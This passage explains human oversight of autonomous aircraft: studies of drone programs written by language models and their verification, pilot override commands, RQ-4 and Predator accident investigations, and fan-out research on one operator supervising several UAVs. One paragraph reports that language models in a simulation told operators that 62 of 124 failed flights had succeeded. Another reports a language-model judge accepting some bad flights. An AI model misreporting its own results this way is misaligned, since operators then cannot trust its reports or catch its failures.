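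In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) measured how many faulty programs get past different checks. Language models wrote programs for five kinds of mission: delivery, farm survey, cable inspection, radio-tower inspection, and searching for and following a target. Of 293 programs, 151 passed checks of their syntax, commands and apparent match with the order, but 103 of these failed in simulation. Without the check on the simulated flight, drones on delivery missions flew straight into a building in eight of ten runs, and all ten farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field.

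Each failed check produced a description of the fault, which the model used to write a new program. With up to 15 attempts, the success rate rose from 34% to 88% for o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 42% to 94%.

The success rates depend partly on a language model's judgement of whether each simulated flight did what the order required. By default, the same model wrote the programs and judged the flights, with different instructions and evidence for each task, so it could repeat its mistakes when judging. Astu and colleagues compared its judgements with those of experts on 15 flights. The model accepted all three good flights and three of the 12 bad ones. A run counted as successful once the checks had accepted a program, so some of the 88% may be programs that an expert would reject, but the sample is too small to estimate how many.

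*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) tested formal verification of plans for ground robots on farms. One language model wrote the plan, while another worked separately from the same order to write the formal requirement. A third model, from a different company, judged whether examples that met the requirement also matched the order. Conventional software then checked the plan against the requirement. The first two models could compare only the number of tasks each had found, because sharing anything more made them less independent.

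This arrangement could catch misunderstandings. One order was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings between the trees, two of each tree or one of each. The third model rejected a wrong interpretation, and the model that had written the requirement corrected it. Of 14 test missions, 11 succeeded in all five attempts.

But one farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, yet a mission with a 300-foot row passed in all five attempts. The formal requirement covered the order of the robot's actions but not whether they would fit in the field, so the robot could have driven out of it.

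A separate check can show whether a mission is possible. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026), such a check found that a vehicle could not reach one of its goals because a school zone was closed at that time of day, which exposed a flaw in the language model's translation of the order. The check would miss a mistranslation that still produced a possible mission.

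### Limits between the model and the aircraft

Engineers can also place fixed limits between a language model and the autopilot. In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) had a model turn each order into a complete list of permitted actions, such as "take off to 5 metres" and "move forward 3 metres". Separate software then checked every movement against an altitude range and a geofence. In simulated tests with 108 orders, orders that gave exact distances or positions produced the most reliable plans. Orders to search for an object were harder, because the drone had to recognise the object first.

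The software cancels a movement that would cross the geofence, but it replaces an altitude that is too high or too low with the nearest permitted one. If an operator requests photographs from 200 metres and the limit is 120, the quadcopter flies safely at 120 metres. Each photograph then covers less ground, so the survey may have gaps.

Ramos Silva and Burke (*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, 2026) had 11 language models fly simulated aircraft, mostly by sending one command at a time. On six routine missions, eight models passed at least 90% of their flights with ArduPilot, and seven did with PX4. The scores left out whether the aircraft held position for about ten seconds after take-off, as instructed. Only 26 of 110 flights came within two seconds of that time. With the hold included, one model reached 90% with ArduPilot and three did with PX4.

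A common mistake was to send the next command before the aircraft had finished the last one. The server between the model and the aircraft returned "success" when the autopilot accepted a movement command, and models took this to mean that the aircraft had arrived. Across all the tests, the models told the operator that 62 of 124 failed flights had succeeded. The geofence was more reliable. When told to send the aircraft 50 kilometres away, the models declined in 48 of 110 flights, and the server blocked the command in the other 62.

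A fixed script flew the routine missions faster than the language models and with exact timing. It passed every routine mission once the researchers had corrected faults in their server. Language models were more useful when the order didn't specify every detail. They succeeded in 37 of 51 flights when asked to find the nearest hospital on a map, fly there and return.

### What an approver has to understand

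Yuan and colleagues' system turns an order into a flight path in under three seconds. An RQ-4 crew must be given four hours to study one mission, and the system could write 4,800 plans in that time. If an organisation uses that speed to fly more missions but gives its approvers no more time, they will have to approve most plans without checking them.

Before approving a plan, the approver needs to know what the person who ordered the mission wanted, because the plan alone does not show what the software assumed or left out, such as the urgency of a medicine delivery. When one pilot asked Yuan and colleagues' system for a forest patrol without giving the number of aircraft, it planned for one. The pilot had wanted five and noticed the difference. Software could make such problems easier to spot by listing its assumptions next to the map, along with any words in the order that had no effect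 on the plan.

The approver also needs to know what the checks covered. "Verified" could mean that the file has no missing fields, or that the aircraft completed the route in a simulation without wind. Approval should cover failures as well as normal flight, so the approver should be able to say where the aircraft will go if the link fails at the farthest point, and which check tested that.

If a model sends commands one at a time, there is no complete plan to approve. A person can approve only the order and its limits, such as the geofence, maximum altitude and latest landing time. The aircraft might make any flight within those limits, so the approver has to be willing to accept the worst such flight.

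## Watching the flight and stepping in

Once the aircraft is flying an approved plan, the operator has to check that the flight matches it and decide when to intervene. The display must therefore show what the aircraft is doing and what it will do next. Major Jim Molinari's *Global Hawk Operational Overview*, an undated briefing from Global Hawk's early years that the FAA hosts online, shows a proposed pilot display. The display pairs the actual altitude and airspeed with the commanded values, names the current mode and lists the next waypoint.

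In the example on the display, the aircraft was at 53,200 feet and the commanded altitude was 75,000 feet. The mode was "AUTO CLIMB", so the aircraft was still climbing. Without knowing the mode, the pilot could mistake the difference of more than 20,000 feet for a serious fault.

### Six commands that depart from the file

Molinari's table lists six commands that let a pilot depart from the mission file. It describes the aircraft of that time, and later software may work differently.

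| Command | What the pilot takes over | What the aircraft keeps doing | Terrain warning in the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-track control | Altitude and airspeed | Steers along the stored route | None |
| Override control | Heading, altitude, rate of climb or descent, and airspeed | Stays stable and follows the commanded values | None |
| Suspend | When to interrupt the route | Flies a stored holding pattern | Avoidance not guaranteed |
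| Go to | The choice of waypoint | Flies there and resumes the mission file | Avoidance not guaranteed until it passes the waypoint |
| Return to base | When to go home | Flies the stored C-2 route | None |
| Land | When to land | Joins or continues the stored approach | Avoidance not guaranteed |

The pilot's override could not make the aircraft climb or descend faster than 1,600 feet per minute, and the pilot could not slow it to more than 10 knots below its scheduled speed.

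Three of the commands came with a warning because they can take the aircraft off the route that planners checked for obstacles. For example, if the route bends around a mountain between waypoints 10 and 12, a pilot who sends the aircraft directly from 10 to 12 sends it over the mountain. This is harmless at 50,000 feet, since Everest is about 29,000 feet high, but during a climb or descent the aircraft could hit the mountain.

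The holding pattern covers a large area. Above 14,000 feet, each straight side takes a minute and a half to fly. At 350 knots and 20 degrees of bank, the pattern is about 34 kilometres long and 18 wide, and one lap takes just over eight minutes. A pilot can order it almost anywhere, so planners cannot easily check the ground under every possible pattern.

No terrain warning occurred under override control, but that does not guarantee that it is safe. A pilot who chooses both the heading and the altitude has left the checked route. On-track control keeps the aircraft over the route, but the pilot can still choose an altitude that is too low for the terrain.

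### A new value or a new route

On-track control and override control change values such as altitude. The "go to", "return to base" and "land" commands change which stored instructions the aircraft follows next.

Changing one value in the mission file is usually quicker than changing the route. To climb above a thunderstorm, a pilot can enter a new altitude and leave the rest of the file alone. But if the destination airfield closes, the aircraft needs a different route. Raising the altitude alone gains some time, but the aircraft may then continue towards the closed airfield and try to land. Before choosing between the two changes, the pilot has to know which stored instruction the aircraft will follow after it reaches the new value.

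A setting can also stay in effect after the reason for it no longer applies. In American airspace, Air Combat Command advises RQ-4 pilots to request a 2,000-foot band of altitudes and fly in the middle of it. A pilot cleared from 51,000 to 53,000 feet flies at 52,000 and sets the aircraft's maximum altitude to 53,000. If controllers later move the aircraft to the band from 49,000 to 51,000 feet, the pilot has to lower the maximum as well. Otherwise the old setting still lets the aircraft climb 2,000 feet above the new band.

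### Blocking a go-around

Sometimes the pilot has to stop the aircraft from doing something. A Global Hawk coming in to land passes an initial approach fix, where the approach begins, and then a final approach fix, where it starts the last descent to the runway. After the final fix, it can break off the landing and climb away, which is called going around.

In Molinari's briefing, a land command given before the aircraft reached the initial fix made it fly to that fix and follow the stored approach. Once the aircraft had passed the fix, the same command became "must land", which disabled the automatic go-around.

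Cantwell blocked a go-around because of icing. If there is an icing layer between 4,000 and 8,000 feet, an aircraft descending at 1,600 feet per minute spends two and a half minutes in it. Climbing back through the whole layer and descending again at the same rate adds five minutes. An aircraft that already carries ice may not stay controllable that long. Air Combat Command requires a working ice detection system before take-off, but the pilot still has to judge whether another trip through the ice is more dangerous than the landing.

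Blocking the go-around also removes a safeguard. The aircraft normally breaks off a landing because it has detected a problem, such as poor navigation data or a bad approach angle. A pilot should check for these problems before blocking the go-around, because afterwards the aircraft will continue towards the runway despite them.

### The crash at Grand Forks

According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* (2022), an RQ-4B crew at Grand Forks changed a value on 6 August 2021 when the aircraft needed a new route.

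The aircraft had been flying for nearly 14 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*. At about 6:16 a.m., the pilot's workstation in the mission ground station locked up, and the aircraft turned for home on a stored route. It was at 54,000 feet. An earlier override had put it 19,000 feet higher than originally planned, according to FlightGlobal's *USAF pins RQ-4B loss on crew error, control logic ignorance*.

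The stored route included a descent, but the aircraft did not begin it while the locked station was connected. The pilot was supposed to cut the link but did not do so before the aircraft reached the initial approach fix. By then, losing the extra 19,000 feet alone would take almost 12 minutes at 1,600 feet per minute, or about 70 nautical miles at 350 knots, although the automatic descent may have been faster. The aircraft was too high at the final approach fix and began a stored go-around.

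The first pilot then cut the link. A second pilot and an instructor at the launch and recovery station connected to the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, they had orders to save the flight and continue the mission. The second pilot took too long to set up the workstation, which delayed control of the aircraft, and then sent an altitude override.

The override left the go-around route in place. The aircraft returned to the final approach fix about 4,000 feet too high, and neither the pilot nor the instructor noticed. They also did not know that the stored logic had no second go-around. The aircraft would try to land after passing the fix again unless someone commanded a new route, and nobody did.

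The aircraft flew past the base and crashed in a farm field 6.8 miles (10.9 kilometres) north of the runway. The *USAF RQ-4B Accident Report*, published by the British aviation safety reporting programme CHIRP, puts the impact at 7:27, which was 71 minutes after the lockup. No one was injured.

An error of 4,000 feet is very large this close to landing. On a typical approach slope of 3 degrees, an aircraft that far above the slope reaches the ground

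4,000 ÷ tan 3° = 76,000 feet

or about 14 miles, beyond the intended point. The Global Hawk came down sooner than that, so it had probably lost some of the extra height, but not enough to reach the runway.

The accident board found that the second pilot's choice of commands and the instructor's failure to give enough help caused the accident. It also found that the first pilot's late disconnection and the workstation lockup contributed significantly. No written procedure covered sending many status requests in a short time, which the first pilot had done just before the lockup.

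### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a misunderstanding of what the automation is currently set to do. A person may then send a valid command and expect the wrong result. This fits the second crew's situation well. They ordered an altitude while the aircraft was on a go-around that would end in a landing attempt, and their order did not cancel that attempt. The investigators did not include mode confusion in their list of four human factors, which did include a wrong choice of action and "pressing", or pushing on beyond reasonable limits.

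The crew missed two things. The first was the aircraft's excess height, which they might have noticed by watching more carefully, though it could have been easy to miss. On a display like the one in Molinari's briefing, the actual and commanded altitudes agree once an override has taken effect, so a pilot sees the problem only by comparing them with the altitude the next waypoint requires.

The second was the rule that the aircraft would not go around again. A crew has to know this from training or see on the display that the aircraft will land after the next fix unless someone gives it a new route, because they can't learn it by watching the altitude.

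CHIRP judged that the pilots quickly fell behind the stored logic and got further behind as the flight went on. It concluded that future civilian UAV pilots will need very thorough training in how such logic unfolds. It also suggested that the aircraft would have been less likely to stay too high with a pilot on board. That is plausible, because a pilot in the cockpit might have seen that the runway was too far below, although airline pilots can lose track of their automation too.

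### Thirty-five seconds near Lone Pine

The right command could probably have saved the aircraft at Grand Forks. On 21 June 2017, another RQ-4B broke up near Lone Pine, California, so quickly that its crew had almost no chance to help. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs the accident from the aircraft's recordings.

A crew from Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, was flying the aircraft back to Beale after a wing repair at Edwards. The aircraft had four navigators, units that measure its position and movement, including how far it is tilted. The flight computer used them in a fixed order of preference. Shortly after take-off, the pilot switched off the first two, as the standard procedure required. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released* describes two navigators on and two off as the normal configuration.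 The computer then relied on the third navigator, which began to produce false data about 49 minutes into the flight.

| Seconds after the first false data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The navigator reports a roll to the left that is not happening |
| 3 | The aircraft rolls right to correct it |
| 5.5 | The aircraft has rolled about 152 degrees, so it is nearly upside down |
| 17 | The aircraft regains control of its roll, but is diving and still gaining speed |
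| 23.5 | The airspeed reaches the highest value the instruments can show |
| 33.9 | The structure probably fails |
| 35 | The recording ends |

The engine stayed at full throttle during the dive. The wreckage fell along a path about 11 nautical miles long, and the Air Force lost a $79 million aircraft.

When two navigators disagree, a computer can detect that one is wrong but may not be able to determine which. With more navigators switched on, it has a better chance of identifying the faulty one. The two that the pilot had switched off were working normally. The board found that if they had been on, the aircraft would have used the first of them and had accurate data. Tests never revealed why the third navigator failed.

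Both ground stations lost their links during the dive, then received one last packet showing the aircraft at an unusual angle and descending at the maximum rate. An earlier warning would not have helped much. According to Molinari, the designers expected the aircraft to avoid unusual attitudes, so they gave it no means of recovering from one. The pilot could only end the flight or wait to see whether the aircraft recovered by itself. An override would probably have failed too, because the aircraft would have used the same false data to carry it out.

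The board found no evidence that human factors contributed to the accident. That finding covers the crew's performance on the day, but people also wrote the procedure that left the aircraft relying on two navigators. The 2026 manual requires all four navigators to be working before take-off. That rule would not have prevented this crash, because the two navigators that were needed worked but were switched off.

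### Handing over an aircraft in flight

On a long mission, an incoming pilot has to learn in minutes what the outgoing pilot has learned over hours. This can distract both of them. In October 2009, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile crashed into mountains in Afghanistan while a pilot in the war zone was handing it over to one in the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that investigators blamed "channelized attention", meaning the two operators had lost track of the wider situation.

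Under the RQ-4 manual, pilots normally may not start the changeover briefing or transfer command until the aircraft can fly without intervention throughout the briefing and handover. They can make an exception for operational reasons.

In the earlier example, an RQ-4 flying straight towards a border has to start its turn 17 kilometres away. To finish before the turn, a 15-minute briefing has to begin at least 179 kilometres from the border. It may be simpler to hold the briefing after the aircraft has turned.

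A pilot must hand over control even for a toilet break. A relief pilot can take over for up to ten minutes, but not so that the first pilot can eat or make a phone call. The relief pilot must be rested and briefed on the situation, the route and the contingencies.

Handovers between ground stations have further conditions. Before the launch and recovery crew can land the aircraft alone, they need two stable links and a working radio connection to air traffic control. The mission crew must confirm that the sensors are ready to shut down and that certain stored settings are correct. The landing pilot can also ask the mission crew to keep a link until the aircraft has shut down.

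Other stations may follow a flight, which is called shadowing. They may not send commands or activate a link to take control unless the pilot in command approved this before the shadowing began. Otherwise, the aircraft could receive conflicting instructions from two crews who each think they are in charge.

After the first crew's workstation failed, the second crew at Grand Forks connected to the aircraft when it was already going around, so they had no quiet time to learn about the flight.

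### A camera lever that stopped an engine

A handover can also fail because the new controls have different settings from the old ones. On 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection's Predator B was patrolling the Mexican border at night when a lever for adjusting the camera stopped its engine, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

The ground station had two almost identical consoles. Normally a pilot flew the aircraft from one while a Border Patrol agent controlled the camera from the other. Both consoles had the same lever, but it had a different function on each.

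| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console controlling the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

The lever on the camera console was usually in the middle. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could take over the camera console, but first had to move its lever forward. A checklist included this step.

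According to Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, which reproduces the NTSB's account, the pilot took over at 3 a.m. and the console locked up shortly afterwards. The pilot, who later described being in a "hurry", switched to the other console without using the checklist. The lever there was still in the middle, so switching consoles cut off the fuel.

The pilot could see the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The camera console did not normally show engine data on its main display, and every fault had the same warning tone. The pilot thought the second console had locked up too. The pilot and a technician cut the link so that the aircraft would follow its stored lost-link route. That route began with a climb to 15,000 feet, which was impossible without engine power.

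To save battery power, the aircraft shut down its satellite link and its transponder. It then glided too low for the ground station's radio to reach it and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring no one. The second console had been working throughout, and the NTSB found that a pilot who quickly recognised the problem should have been able to restart the engine. A US Coast Guard crew had restarted the engine of a very similar aircraft in July 2004, after a change of consoles cut off its fuel.

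The consoles had locked up nine times in three months, including twice that day before take-off. Spare parts were scarce, so a technician had swapped processor cards between the two consoles to get the aircraft flying. The pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B and had not completed handover training. Most of the pilot's UAV experience was on an earlier Predator, which had no such lever to match. Customs and Border Protection had approved the pilot to fly only with an instructor in the ground station, but the instructor was in another building.

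After the accident, engineers proposed blocking any transfer while the levers on the two consoles are in different positions. This would protect a pilot who forgets the checklist, but it could delay an urgent transfer. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) also recommended having a backup pilot, or someone who could provide the same level of safety, readily available.

Having another person present does not always help. U.S. Air Force investigators described a similar accident on 8 March 2016, when the throttle on a Predator's second console was at idle. The idle throttle and an automatic speed setting together commanded a descent that ended in a crash. The emergency checklists were unclear, and an instructor's unscheduled presence added to the confusion.

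The throttle lever and the engine can be at different settings even when nobody changes consoles. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025) covers the loss of a $21.5 million Reaper, a larger relative of the Predator, at Kanoya in Japan in August 2023. The aircraft had just touched down, and the pilot had moved the throttle lever to idle. Air Combat Command found that the link failed three seconds later and the aircraft automatically went to full power to go around. The lever was still at idle, so it no longer matched the engine's power.

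An incoming Global Hawk crew can inherit an altitude override or an old maximum altitude from the previous crew. The crew has no throttle lever, and these settings may be harder to notice than a lever left in the wrong position.

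## One person supervising several aircraft

A single Global Hawk needs several people to operate it. Armed forces would like one person to supervise several aircraft instead, because trained people are scarce and an aircraft that follows its mission file needs only occasional attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite simulations in which one person controlled between one and 12 UAVs, with varying amounts of automation. They then tried to calculate how many UAVs one person can control.

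### Fan-out

The usual estimate of how many aircraft one person can supervise, called fan-out, comes from research on ground robots. It requires measuring neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long an aircraft can fly without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to bring performance back to that level.

Suppose the neglect time is 120 seconds and the interaction time is 30 seconds. Once the operator has dealt with aircraft A, it needs nothing for 120 seconds. In that time the operator can spend 30 seconds each on aircraft B, C, D and E, and gets back to A just as it needs help again. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other aircraft, and adding A gives the total:

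fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

Each aircraft takes 30 seconds of the operator's time in every 150, so five aircraft take all of it. But Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when tasks filled more than 70% of their time. At that limit, the operator can work for 105 seconds of each 150-second cycle, which is enough for three aircraft but not four.

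The calculation also assumes that no two aircraft need help at the same time. If each of the five needs help a fifth of the time, at random moments, at least two will need it at once about 26% of the time, even ignoring the delay that queues cause. With three aircraft, the figure is about 10%.

Real problems are often worse than randomly timed ones, because one event can affect every aircraft at once. If an airfield closes and all five aircraft need a new route, the last one waits two minutes while the operator deals with the other four. An RQ-4D flying at 350 knots covers 21.6 kilometres in that time, which is more than the 17 kilometres the pilot needed to turn before the border in the earlier example.

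### Three kinds of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell argue that fan-out is too optimistic because aircraft have to wait for people. They describe three causes.

An interaction wait occurs while the operator is still working on an aircraft's problem. For example, a new mission may take a long time to plan, and the aircraft keeps flying in the meantime. The formula doesn't add this wait separately because the interaction time already includes it.

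A queue wait occurs when the operator knows that an aircraft needs help but is busy with another one. People can switch quickly between complex problems, but they solve them one at a time.

An awareness wait occurs when an aircraft needs help and the operator has not noticed. It can last from seconds to minutes. The operator lacks what researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

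With queue waits and awareness waits included, the formula becomes

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue waits + awareness waits) + 1

If the waits in the example add up to 30 seconds per cycle, the number of aircraft one person can supervise falls from five to three (120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3). With waits of 10 seconds the number would be four, and with waits of 90 seconds it would be two.

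Cummings and Mitchell add the waits to the interaction time because they see them as time the operator should have spent helping the aircraft. That makes sense for awareness waits, when the operator is not working on anything else, but less sense for queue waits. While aircraft C waits, the operator is working on B, and the formula already counts that work as B's interaction time. The estimate may therefore be too low for an operator whose waits are mostly queue waits.

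### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes identical aircraft on independent tasks, so it poorly fits two UAVs that have to arrive together, or a fast jet and a small quadcopter. It also cannot separate out the time a person needs to understand one aircraft's situation again after thinking about another. Cummings and Mitchell could record which aircraft a person had selected, but not when that person had understood its problem.

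Someone also has to decide what counts as acceptable performance. A UAV might stay on its route for 120 seconds without help but keep a moving lorry in view for only 30. If the task is to follow the lorry, the fan-out in the example drops from five to two for the same aircraft and operator. The formula also leaves out mistakes. An operator who takes 30 seconds to enter the wrong altitude has the same interaction time as one who takes 30 seconds to enter the right one.

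For reasons like these, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme replaced the average times with probabilities in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. Their model estimates how a vehicle's situation changes with and without an operator's help, how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one the operator will choose.

In a test of the model, 64 people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles. The vehicles had eight minutes to collect objects from a building before it blew up. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a camera image. Teams collected more objects as they grew from two vehicles to six, but teams of eight did no better than teams of six. Teams of six and eight also left more vehicles in the building than teams of four.

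Software helped some participants by suggesting cities, and was right about 70% to 75% of the time. Vehicles could also choose their own destinations unless the operator objected within 15 seconds. People with both kinds of help collected significantly more objects than people with neither, but they did not lose significantly fewer vehicles. Saving a vehicle depended on a precise decision near the deadline. The model matched the number of objects collected almost exactly but slightly overestimated vehicle losses in large teams.

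These were simulated ground vehicles inside a building, so six is a poor guide to how many aircraft one person can supervise. The pattern is more useful, because an organisation that judged the teams only by the objects they collected would have chosen six vehicles over four without noticing that it lost more vehicles.

### Four UAVs and twelve people

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the MIT experiment that supplied the waiting times. Each participant supervised four simulated UAVs on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes on their own, and participants dealt with changes such as new threats, new targets and system failures.

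The researchers gave participants one of four levels of decision support, with three people at each level.

| Level | What the display offered | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets and times | The participant |
| Passive | The same information on a coloured timeline | The participant |
| Active | The timeline, warnings of busy periods and suggested delays | The participant |
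| Super active | The timeline and a veto box for each action | The software, unless the participant objected within 30 seconds |

The super active level is management by exception. Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes and one with 13. In the busier session, two or three changes sometimes occurred within a single minute.

People using management by exception had the shortest total waits and understood the current situation best, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. In the busier session they scored significantly higher than people at the active level, but not significantly higher than people at the manual or passive level. They also had less spare attention than the researchers expected. They answered questions from a simulated commander about as slowly as people at the manual level, and more slowly than people at the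 passive and active levels. Keeping track of the automation may have taken up some of their attention.

In the busier session, participants did worst with the active level, which gave the most advice. Its display highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and participants tried to eliminate these periods by requesting later attack times. One delay often caused a conflict elsewhere in the schedule, so they requested another. They gave warnings about the distant future as much weight as warnings about the next few minutes, although the distant ones were much less reliable. While rearranging the schedule, they neglected aircraft that needed immediate help.

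Most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed. Cummings and Mitchell report that these awareness waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction waits and 35 for queue waits. Awareness waits made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Their correlation with scores was −0.89, by far the strongest of the three types.

When the researchers added these waits to the fan-out formula, the estimated number of aircraft fell by 36% with management by exception and by up to 67% with other kinds of support. An original estimate of five aircraft would drop to about three in the best case and fewer than two in the worst. Faster software can shorten the queue and the interaction, but it helps much less when the operator is looking at the wrong aircraft.

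With only three people per level, one unusually good or bad participant could change a result. None of the 12 had flown UAVs operationally, and the simulation ran about four times faster than real time. A real crew would have longer to notice each problem but would also have to stay alert for hours.

### Eight wrong strikes

During each session, the orders removed some targets from the list. A message and a sound alerted the participant, who then had to make sure that no aircraft attacked those targets. Participants destroyed seven of them in the busier session and one in the quieter session. Each person had roughly three chances to make this mistake in the busier session and two in the quieter one, so the error rate was about 19% in the busier session and 4% in the quieter one.

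The summary of Mitchell and colleagues says that management by exception led to more strikes on "friendly" targets, but the researchers counted strikes on any target no longer on the list, friendly or not. People using management by exception made more of these mistakes than people at the passive and active levels, but people at the manual level made the most. With only eight mistakes, none of the differences between levels was statistically significant.

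The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that heavy workload leads to wrong strikes than that management by exception does. It also gives reason to doubt that the veto box is the main safeguard. Operators using management by exception correctly stopped 13 attacks, but they used the veto box for only five. More often they deleted the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and were not just reacting to a box.

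### Consent or exception with several aircraft

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell summarise two earlier studies by Heath Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervised up to four simulated UAVs. Management by consent produced the best performance and situation awareness in the 2002 study, but there was no difference in the 2004 study.

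The two experiments compared different things, which may explain why the MIT result looks like the opposite of the 2002 result. Cummings and Mitchell treat their active level as the closest match to consent, but at that level the software only suggested changes to the schedule, whereas a true consent system would prepare an attack and wait for approval. Ruff and colleagues also gave the whole aircraft a single level of automation, while the MIT researchers changed only the support for the mission and kept navigation the same. The active level's poor results may be due more to its distracting warnings than to consent.

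The choice between management by consent and management by exception matters more with several aircraft because the operator is more often busy with something else. Suppose five aircraft each need 30 seconds of the operator's attention at the same moment. Under management by exception, if each aircraft acts after 30 seconds unless the operator objects, the operator can consider only one action in time. The other four go ahead unchecked, even though the operator could formally veto each one. Under management by consent, the last aircraft would wait two minutes before the operator turned to it.

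A two-minute delay is acceptable for taking a photograph but far too long for avoiding a collision. One aircraft could therefore use both arrangements, turning away from other traffic under management by exception but releasing a weapon only with the operator's consent. Cummings and Mitchell similarly doubt that management by exception is suitable for weapons, even though it produced good overall scores, but think that high levels of automation may suit reconnaissance.

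### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a computer's advice without checking it. It can lead people to follow a bad recommendation, or to miss a problem because the computer did not point it out. Ordinary trust is different and can be well founded, as when someone accepts a route after comparing it with the latest orders.

Cummings and Mitchell suspect that automation bias explains the wrong strikes under management by exception. Participants readily changed the routes, which they saw as their own job, but seemed reluctant to interfere with arming and firing, which they had come to see as the software's. This is plausible, but it can't explain the mistakes at the manual level, where no software fired for the participants. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that those participants were overloaded or were concentrating on a fixed routine for scanning the display.

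People can also have good practical reasons for not checking the software's recommendations. If five aircraft each make one recommendation every 150 seconds, the operator receives 120 an hour. At 20 seconds per check, checking them all takes 40 minutes of every hour. If the software is right 99% of the time, the operator will find about one mistake in those 40 minutes. An operator who also has other work will soon start to skip checks, usually without any harm.

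Reducing the number of recommendations that need a person, and showing the evidence for the rest, would help more than telling operators to be more careful, which does not give them back those 40 minutes. In the MIT experiment, the key evidence was a change to the orders, which appeared in a message window separate from the timeline. If the veto box had included "removed from orders at 12:07", the participant could have checked the attack at a glance.

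### What people use in late 2026

Many UAVs can take off together without sharing an operator or coordinating with each other. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, because people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shaheds, which are one-way attack UAVs.

The clearest evidence of regular use comes from Ukrainian supply flights. According to *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep the aircraft from colliding. The UAVs take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS, which Russian jamming can disrupt. The operator can switch between aircraft with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission.

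The Da Vinci Wolves battalion was among the first units to use the system regularly, and doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry does not say how many UAVs each operator supervises, or whether the battalion also received more aircraft or people that month. The ministry is still working to expand the system's use.

Those last manual minutes probably limit how many aircraft one person can supervise. Suppose a flight takes 30 minutes and the operator flies the last three by hand. The basic fan-out is 27 ÷ 3 + 1 = 10 aircraft, but only if they arrive at least three minutes apart. If two arrive together, one has to wait near the front line. Staggering the launches helps space them out.

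Ukraine has also put one person in charge of several aircraft in attacks. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported in August that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, was assigning one pilot to a raid by five bombers because of a shortage of people. The report does not show how often the unit flies this way. In an opinion article, *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) argue that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that NATO should quickly follow.

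The US programmes are at an earlier stage. According to Breaking Defense (2026), each vehicle needed at least one trained operator to direct it constantly in all but the most basic tasks. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and its partners opened a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one person command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. The competition offered up to $100 million in prizes (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads one of the partner organisations, wanted people to give orders in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus.

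This resembles Miller's idea of delegating goals and limits to software. It would also have the problems of language models that misread an order. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon announced progress on 19 November 2026 but will publish the results only when the competition ends. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many vehicles one person managed, or how well.

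The largest groups exist in simulation. Grosvenor and colleagues report that their company's software coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. A person sets the aims and limits, approves important actions and can override the software. Nobody could supervise 200 aircraft one by one, because at 30 seconds each, a single round would take 100 minutes. Even if each aircraft needed only one approval an hour, the person would have 18 seconds for each. The person therefore has to command groups, and fan-out is the number of groups rather than the number of aircraft.

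### A pilot who is already busy

The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct UAVs, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, while flying their own jets. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the Air Force has ordered two designs into production and expects them to enter service around the end of the decade. F-22 pilots should be the first to direct them from the air. Suggested ratios range from three to eight UAVs per crewed jet, but the Air Force has not made clear how many it expects one person to manage.

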